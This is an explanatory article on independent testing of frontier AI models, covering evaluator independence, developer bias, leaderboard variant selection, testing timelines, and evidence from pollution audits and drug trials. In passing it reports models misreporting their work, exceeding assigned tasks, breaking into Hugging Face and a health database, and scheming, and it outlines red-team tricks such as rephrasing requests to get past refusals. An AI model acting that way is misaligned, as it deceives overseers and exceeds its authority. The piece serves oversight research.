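# Independent evaluation of AI systems: why outside testers can be less biased, and how to secure and judge their work

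## Who tests AI models and what makes a test independent

The companies that build large AI models, called developers, test them before release and often afterwards to learn what the models can do and what harm could result. Two of the largest developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish test results in system cards, documents that usually come out with a new model and describe its risks. Developers' own staff do much of this testing. Outside evaluators are people or organizations that test a model or a developer's practices without being part of the developer. Developers invite some of them, and others test models without an invitation. An outsider seems to have less reason than an employee to want a good result, but how far this is true depends on who chose the outsider, who pays, and what the developer can keep out of the report.

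### What the tests examine

Most outside testing concerns capability, or what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Evaluators focus most on skills that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking and the biology behind weapons. They also test propensity, or what a model tends to do without instruction, such as lying to a user or taking actions nobody assigned to it. Capability and propensity need separate tests because a model that can deceive may seldom do so. Evaluators also try to get past safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account checks a developer uses to stop people who might misuse a dangerous capability.

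An evaluator can also check whether a company follows its published safety policy, guards its models against theft, and controls how its own staff use unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments dealt mostly with models and seldom with the companies that develop them.

Test results inform several decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage procedure. The developer first measures whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. If a model behaves badly in a test, the developer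 may disclose the behaviour or postpone the launch, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Brundage and colleagues argue that business customers, investors and insurers also need test results to judge these systems well.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. Evaluators told NPR much the same in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it was very hard to make sure that results held outside the test setting. But he thought the tests had produced fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat at their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

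### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. A common form is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the AI Security Institute hides a "flag" in a target computer system, gives the model software tools, and records whether the model finds the flag. Evaluators can run the same tasks on the next model and compare the scores.

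Red teamers deliberately try to make a system fail, adjusting their approach to how the model responds. For example, a chemist might ask about a forbidden compound in an unusual notation to see whether a safeguard that catches its common name misses it. This takes a lot of human labour, and the AI Security Institute notes that red teaming often covers fewer subjects than automated tests do and that testers usually try each scenario only once. Red teaming is also better at revealing weaknesses than at showing that a system is safe. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, the equivalent practice in computer security, where an easy break-in proves the defences weak, but a better-equipped attacker might still succeed after a failed attempt.

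An auditor starts from a claim or a standard and gathers evidence to see whether the developer meets it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines "audit" similarly. In one recent case, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the danger of sabotage by its models. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. The reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, which may require no new measurement of the model. In a paper proposing four levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest level. Three of the paper's listed authors work at METR.

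### First, second and third parties

Other industries classify testing by the tester's relation to the product. In the usual classification, as described by NIST, the US standards agency, the first party is generally the supplier or manufacturer, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is an independent body. A developer that tests its own model is therefore a first party, and a government department that tests a model before buying it is a second party.

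Beyond that point writers disagree, usually about how to classify an evaluator whom the developer hires. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, treat such an evaluator as a third party. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook hired to assess how its entry into Myanmar affected human rights. They add that others would refuse to call this "external" oversight, because Facebook paid for it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes hired firms as second parties and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and only an unhired one "third-party".

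ISO/IEC classifies testing by who controls the work. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the consultant belongs to another company. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists regulators as second parties because they represent users, whereas Raji and colleagues give a regulator's check on a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "third-party testing" in a system card unless they know who hired the tester and on what terms.

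### Being outside and being independent

It is easy to establish whether an evaluator is organisationally outside the developer. Independence is a matter of degree, and means freedom from interests and pressures that would reward a particular finding. ISO/IEC distinguishes between independence, meaning freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. A tester can have one without the other. For example, a rival company is free of the developer's control but may still want the developer's model to look bad.

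An outside tester may have very little independence, and sometimes independence isn't the aim. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm the developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer's staff lack. In the last role, a biosecurity specialist, for example, helps the developer's staff by designing tests for internal use.

Testers inside a company can also have some independence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes internal audit, a team that the company pays but that reports directly to the governing body and is independent of the managers whose work it checks. This helps protect the team from pressure from those managers, but it doesn't remove the whole company's interest in a successful launch.

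What usually costs an outside evaluator its independence is the developer's control over the work. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, take up an argument from Raji and colleagues and name four matters on which a developer must give up some control:

- the choice and payment of the evaluator, since a developer that controls both can reward friendly treatment;
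- the scope and methods, since whoever sets them can put an awkward question off limits;
- access to the model, which amounts to a veto over the whole exercise;
- what happens to the results, since a developer that can silence the evaluator can keep a finding from anyone who would act on it.

A developer may give up one of these and keep the rest. For example, an evaluator that is completely free to choose its methods can still do little without access to the model.

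Financial auditing distinguishes independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if no outside interest sways its judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed onlooker would have no reason to suspect that one had. Appearance matters even when the evaluator is honest, because onlookers cannot see its judgement and can only go by its circumstances. The AI Security Institute refers to both kinds when it credits outside evaluation with removing "real or perceived conflicts or biases".

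Evaluators can disclose their ties to AI companies, as METR did in one report. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with those companies. It added that it takes no other payment from them or their employees and decides its own methods. The disclosure helps readers see where bias could arise, though it isn't evidence that any finding changed. Other ties are harder to see, so an assessor who has them may look independent to readers of the report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to assessors who hold shares in an AI company or later take a job at a company they assessed.

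### The kinds of outside evaluator

The best-known outside evaluators are small nonprofit laboratories. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests among other things how well models can carry out AI research on their own. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce's head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Laboratories like these have rare expertise and no shareholders, but they depend on developers' goodwill for access. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before its public release in 2026, but gave it only four. Funding is also a difficulty, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer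 scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who was going to pay for all this work.

Commercial firms can add staff faster, but they often have other business to protect. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator that works inside the company with access to its systems and staff. Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies, and NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Nothing public shows that the arrangement has affected Faculty's judgement, but it creates the appearance of a conflict however good Faculty's work is.

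Government institutes that test AI models include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues report. Government institutes can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack, but they have trouble hiring and retaining specialists and keeping up with the industry.

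Academics are freer to question evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, a point a firm selling evaluations might be slower to make. But that freedom often comes with limited access to the systems. Most evaluators, academic or not, see only what an ordinary user sees.

Researchers who test without an invitation choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's permission. In an older case from facial recognition, NIST's regular test did not measure differences between demographic groups until the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, carried out its *Gender Shades* audit. Raji and colleagues write that NIST had therefore missed for years that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people far more often than white men, in the worst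 cases about 100 times as often. However, uninvited researchers work from the public product and face some legal risk. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for evaluators like those in software security.

Rival developers also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A competitor has the skill and computing power that most outsiders lack, but it also has a commercial interest in the result, which could make it harsh. When the testing is mutual, it could just as well be lenient, because its own models will be tested in return.

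### From GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

Outside testing of the most capable models began in earnest with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Anderljung and colleagues report that the model was evaluated for six months before release, but they do not say how much of that time was outside testing. By the end of 2023, the British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, and fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for outside red teaming. The UK institute has been building its testing team since November 2023.

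More pledges followed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, where many developers promised to support red teaming and evaluation by outsiders. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to new models before and after release. In November, the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in February 2025 the US institute authorised Scale AI, a private company whose main business is supplying AI training data, to assess models on its behalf.

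All of this rested on developers' consent, and it attracted little public attention until September 2026. After several incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise on 12 September. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded evaluation on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat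 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

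## How a developer's own testing can mislead

Even after the pledges of 2026, developers do much of their safety testing in-house. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. The staff who run these tests may be careful and honest, but their employer wants to launch the model. This can lead to interest bias, a shift in results towards what the tester, or whoever pays the tester, wants to find. It can arise without anyone falsifying a number, because an evaluation involves many decisions that reasonable people could make differently, and a slight bias in each can add up.

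### Where an interest can enter

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model is good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards. A low score would let the launch go ahead on schedule.

A developer's staff first choose which tests to run. They could give the model short puzzles with known answers, or build a copy of a company's network and see whether the model can take it over. The puzzles are cheaper, but a model might do badly on them and still be dangerous on a real network. Business needs influence these choices. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One, from a for-profit developer, said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

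A developer's results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show what it can do. They can write better prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on the task or let it try many times. A developer that wants to advertise its model's coding skill has a strong reason to make this effort. It has less reason to do so when testing for dangerous skills, because more effort can only make the model look more dangerous. A finding that the model couldn't do something may therefore mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough.

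There is some evidence that OpenAI has tested its models unevenly. The company had committed to specialised misuse tests, such as for biological weapons, which need extra training on custom data. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, OpenAI did this training only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a model from early 2025, gave a result for the older GPT-4o after extra training but none for newer models. OpenAI responded that no standard requires such training and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

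The staff also decide when to stop testing. If a safeguard fails, they will probably adjust it and test again, which is sensible, but stopping at the first pass is risky. If an inadequate filter has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one run by luck, its chance of passing at least once in three runs is about 66 per cent. Fixing the number of runs in advance and counting all of them would avoid the problem.

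Then someone has to compare the result with a threshold. Suppose the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model solves half the hacking tasks, and this model solves 46 per cent, with a margin of error of 6 points. One manager could accurately say that the model scored below the threshold, and another that it may well be above it. Thresholds written in words, such as "substantial help" to someone making a weapon, leave even more room for interpretation.

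Finally, the developer decides what to publish and when. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published it. OpenAI's system card for Deep Research, a research tool, came out weeks after the product. Neither delay shows that the results were bad, but people were already using both products with no way to find out whether they were.

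### Blind spots that need no motive

Testers with nothing to gain can still miss problems, because they often have similar training to the people who built the model, use the same tools and picture the same kind of user. Kumari reports that Anthropic, in a research paper of November 2026, criticised the common practice of testing safety by sending a model single prompts and counting how often it refuses. A model can refuse a harmful request at first and then help once the user has rephrased it several times, so a team that tested one prompt at a time could sincerely but wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

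The right remedy depends on whether the problem is the developer's interest in the result or assumptions that its staff share. Outside evaluators can help with shared assumptions because they bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system, as NPR reported. A specialist on the developer's own payroll might help just as much, but the employer would still have an interest in the launch. An outsider with no stake in the result who relies on the field's usual tests will probably miss what everyone else misses. NIST had no facial recognition product to sell, yet for years its tests did not measure differences between demographic groups.

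### Publishing only the best of 27

Selective publication is the easiest of these steps to quantify. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200 on some test. Each measured score is the true score plus a small random error. The 27 scores will average close to 1,200, but if the developer publishes only the highest, that score will almost certainly be above 1,200 by chance.

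If the errors follow the usual bell curve and have a standard deviation of σ, the expected value of the highest of N scores is

1,200 + c × σ

where c depends only on N. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. If σ is 10 points, the developer can therefore expect to publish a score of about 1,220, although no variant is better than 1,200 and every measurement was honest. In a test of dangerous skills, where a low score is welcome, publishing only the lowest of 27 would understate the danger by the same amount.

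The number 27 comes from a real case involving Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns these "battles" into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from early 2025 to look for unreleased models, which appear on the site under code names, and asked those models who had made them.

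*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, or 43 including the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The counts are approximate because they rely on what models said about who made them, which can be wrong. The sample also coincided with Meta's launch, so Meta may not always test this many. The paper's later conference abstract adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard.

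The researchers also tested the effect directly by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but a developer that can pick the higher of two such scores still gains from the error. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing by drawing scores at random, and LMArena replied that the result depended on how widely they had chosen to spread those scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place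 and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena ran a simulation with real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The formula above helps explain the disagreement. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly ±21 points. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, σ was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a σ of about 5. Random error shrinks as votes accumulate, so the size of the gain depends largely on how long each variant stays in the Arena.

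LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also argues that a developer may choose a variant because it was lucky or because it is better, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help find the better one. Singh and colleagues reply that a variant can be better at winning Arena votes without being a better model. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

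The worry seems reasonable given what happened with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), who writes a blog about AI tools, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released for download. After Singh and colleagues published their paper, LMArena replied, in a post that Willison also quotes, that it published only the score of the model a developer releases. But the Llama 4 version it had first listed was different from the one people could download.

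By September 2025, LMArena's written policy let any provider test several private variants, as capacity allowed. If a model had collected its votes before release, LMArena would mark its score as preliminary until enough new votes came in. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the score because they played no part in the choice of variant. They don't show how the variants the developer dropped had scored, and Willison argued that those scores would help people judge how well a company was doing. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently and private variants limited, perhaps to three at a time.

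Both sides have interests at stake. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses, and LMArena works with the companies it ranks. For anyone commissioning an evaluation, the most useful detail may be that developers could influence what the leaderboard showed by choosing which variants the public would see, even though the scores came from an outside organisation and from voters with no known stake in them.

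### What developers disclose

Reuel and colleagues made the broadest study of what developers report about their own models. They read 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They looked for seven kinds of social impact:

- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- unequal performance across groups of people;
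- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Each report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party reports averaged 2.64.

This comparison favors the third parties because the researchers found those sources by searching for evaluations of each subject. A paper on bias was included because it had tested for bias, whereas a developer's report was included whatever it covered, and each omission lowered its average. The scores also measure detail rather than the quality of the test. And the researchers left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, which deal with other subjects such as biological weapons, so the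 figures are weak evidence of how developers report the most dangerous capabilities.

The changes over time are better evidence because they compare each developer with itself. Meta reported on bias in detail up to Llama 2 but only vaguely for its most recent release. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Different developers released models in those two quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies.

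A lack of methods can't easily explain why a company stops reporting something it used to report. One interviewee said companies reported nothing about environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Another said the political climate had led their organisation to play down bias. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are. Some companies may have withheld energy figures mainly to hide the scale of their training from rivals, but that too would mean the developer's interests decided what readers learned.

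Not every omission is evidence of interest bias, and some look more like blind spots. Only about 8 per cent of developers' release reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties hardly covered them either. Reuel and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of reliable ways to measure these conditions.

### Shorter testing periods

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester who called this "reckless". The Decoder adds that a former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model still under development,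 because the company might then release a version that nobody had tested.

OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took a team weeks, but automation helps most with tests that already exist. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs for a particular task, or repeat tests that failed.

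Outside evaluators have continued to get little time for testing since then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that the AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch in February 2026. The European Union's code of practice for these models asks for at least 20 business days in most cases. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

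Most of these later figures concern outside testers, and a developer's own staff may have worked with the same model for months. The figures don't show that in-house testing became shorter across the industry, or that more time would have changed any particular result. But testers who run out of time in a capability test are more likely to miss something the model can do than to credit it with a skill it lacks, and that error favours launching the model.

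### When developers find and act on bad results

Developers have advantages as testers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company's internal auditors could give deeper and more continuous assurance than most outside checks, because they are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. The paper also accepts that in-house teams may raise more doubts about independence. Kumari notes that in-house testers can find weaknesses during training, while there is still time to change the safety measures. Only the developer can report some facts with authority, such as where the training data came from and what the work cost.

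A bad release can also hurt the company that made it. Reuel and colleagues found that sensitive content was the most consistently reported subject, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. One said that corporate customers focus on toxic output because it appears in their own risk assessments, and that they care less about bias and unequal performance. This suggests that a developer's interest will distort testing least where a failure would quickly embarrass the company or its customers. Distortion is a greater concern where the harm would fall on other people or take years to appear.

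The clearest example of a developer acting on its own bad results came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing showed more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

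The decision to pause the release must have been inconvenient for OpenAI. The news came out a day before its annual conference for software developers, and OpenAI had meant the model for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding tool. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had become less likely to slack off when a task was difficult. OpenAI could have presented that improvement as a reason to launch, but it didn't, which is good evidence that a commercial interest in a release doesn't always determine how a developer interprets its tests.

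It's harder to say what else the case shows. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to be cautious. It was also under unusual scrutiny after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had accessed an Australian health database. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original report didn't name them. Without knowing the tests, the scores or the standard for passing, an outsider can't tell whether this was a narrow failure or a serious one, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard under less scrutiny.

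Selection is also a problem here, much as it is on the leaderboard. People hear about it when a developer holds back a model at the last minute, but not when the developer reads a borderline result in favour of a launch, because the model is then released. To measure how much a tester's interest in the outcome affects the results, researchers would need cases in which an outsider tested the same model and disagreed, or experiments that change who chooses and pays the inspector.

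## What experiments in other fields show about outside inspectors

In India, researchers have run an experiment that changed who chose and paid the people inspecting factories for pollution. Others have compared drug trials and credit ratings according to who paid for them. These studies help to test the argument for outside evaluation of AI, which rests on three premises:

- an interest in the result shifts what a tester finds;
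- outsiders have less of that interest than the developer's own staff;
- what outsiders lack in knowledge of the system does not cancel the gain from their smaller interest.

The argument needs all three. If testers with a stake in the result report the same things as testers without one, an outsider has no bias to remove. If an outsider depends on the developer for its next contract, the bias may come back. And an impartial evaluator who understands a system poorly could end up further from the truth than a biased employee who understands it well. Most of the evidence from other fields is about how having a stake in the result affects people's judgments. Less of it is about how large a stake outsiders have, and very little is about the knowledge they lack.

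### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, a state in western India, has required yearly outside audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Under the usual system, a plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed a false report.

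Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

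Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked the plants at random, so that 233 entered the changed system and 240 stayed in the usual one. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the changed system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
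- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

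Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the usual system, where the auditors had no warning of such checks. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' readings with a second team's in both groups. The table combines all the pollutants, and its figures for the changed system are sums of the researchers' estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Changed system |
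|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | about 85% | about 67% |
| Repeat measurements | about 56% | about 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

In the usual system, about 29 of every 100 readings were false passes. The changed system cut that by about 80 per cent.

The readings for soot and dust in boiler smoke suggest how auditors arrived at the false passes. Under the usual system, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit, compared with 7 per cent of the auditors' readings. The second team also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues think the auditors reported fewer of these because reporting a narrow pass by default was cheaper than properly documenting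 a very low reading.

Advance notice probably doesn't explain the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, but plants in the changed system also knew the date, and their gap was small. The changed system is also unlikely to have just attracted more honest auditors, because some firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at plants in the changed system. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the repeat measurements, the result pointed the same way, but there were too few readings to be sure.

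All of these auditors were outsiders, so the experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's interests affect the findings. It also shows that an outsider can have a strong interest in pleasing the company it examines. Duflo and colleagues didn't ask plants to measure their own pollution, so they had no insiders to compare the auditors with. But an auditor who reports whatever the plant wants provides no more information than the plant would. Outsiders can therefore be as biased as insiders when the company they examine chooses and pays them.

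Plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the changed system. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the readings varied. The reduction was mainly in waste water, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, reports a 28 per cent reduction for air and water pollutants together.

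The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. About 10 per cent of the plants in the study had their electricity or water cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the experiment. Without a regulator willing to act, more accurate reports might have changed very little.

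The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the changed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as pay for accuracy began, which hints that the pay mattered. But the researchers introduced it for all of those auditors at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, auditors can keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checking. A program that copies only one part, such as the central pool, may therefore not get the same result.

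Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor regulators can choose who audits which plant. J-PAL adds that plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed cost. India's national audit rules, in force since August 2025, also call for random assignment and bar auditors with family or financial ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, told the magazine that audit findings rarely become public and so often go unused. Duflo and colleagues worried instead that, in the long run, the people doing the repeat measurements might start to collude with the auditors.

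### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has far more data on whether a stake in the result shifts findings, though researchers there have mostly had to compare existing studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, brought together 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by source of funding. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

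Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, and the estimate was too uncertain to show a difference.

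The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of method. They were 1.25 times as likely as other studies to have good blinding, which means that patients and researchers didn't know who was getting which treatment. A party with an interest in the result may also have the skill and money to run a tighter study. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies, so a reader who checked only the methods could miss the bias.

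Cochrane writes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison like this can't establish cause. Manufacturers may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think effective, or test their drugs against weak competitors. The review also counts a study as sponsored whether the company carried it out or only helped pay for it, so it can't show whether hired researchers were less biased than the company's own staff.

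Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, got closer to the cause by comparing trials that tested exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor outperformed its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than in trials against the same competitors without that sponsorship. All the trials were randomised and double-blind.

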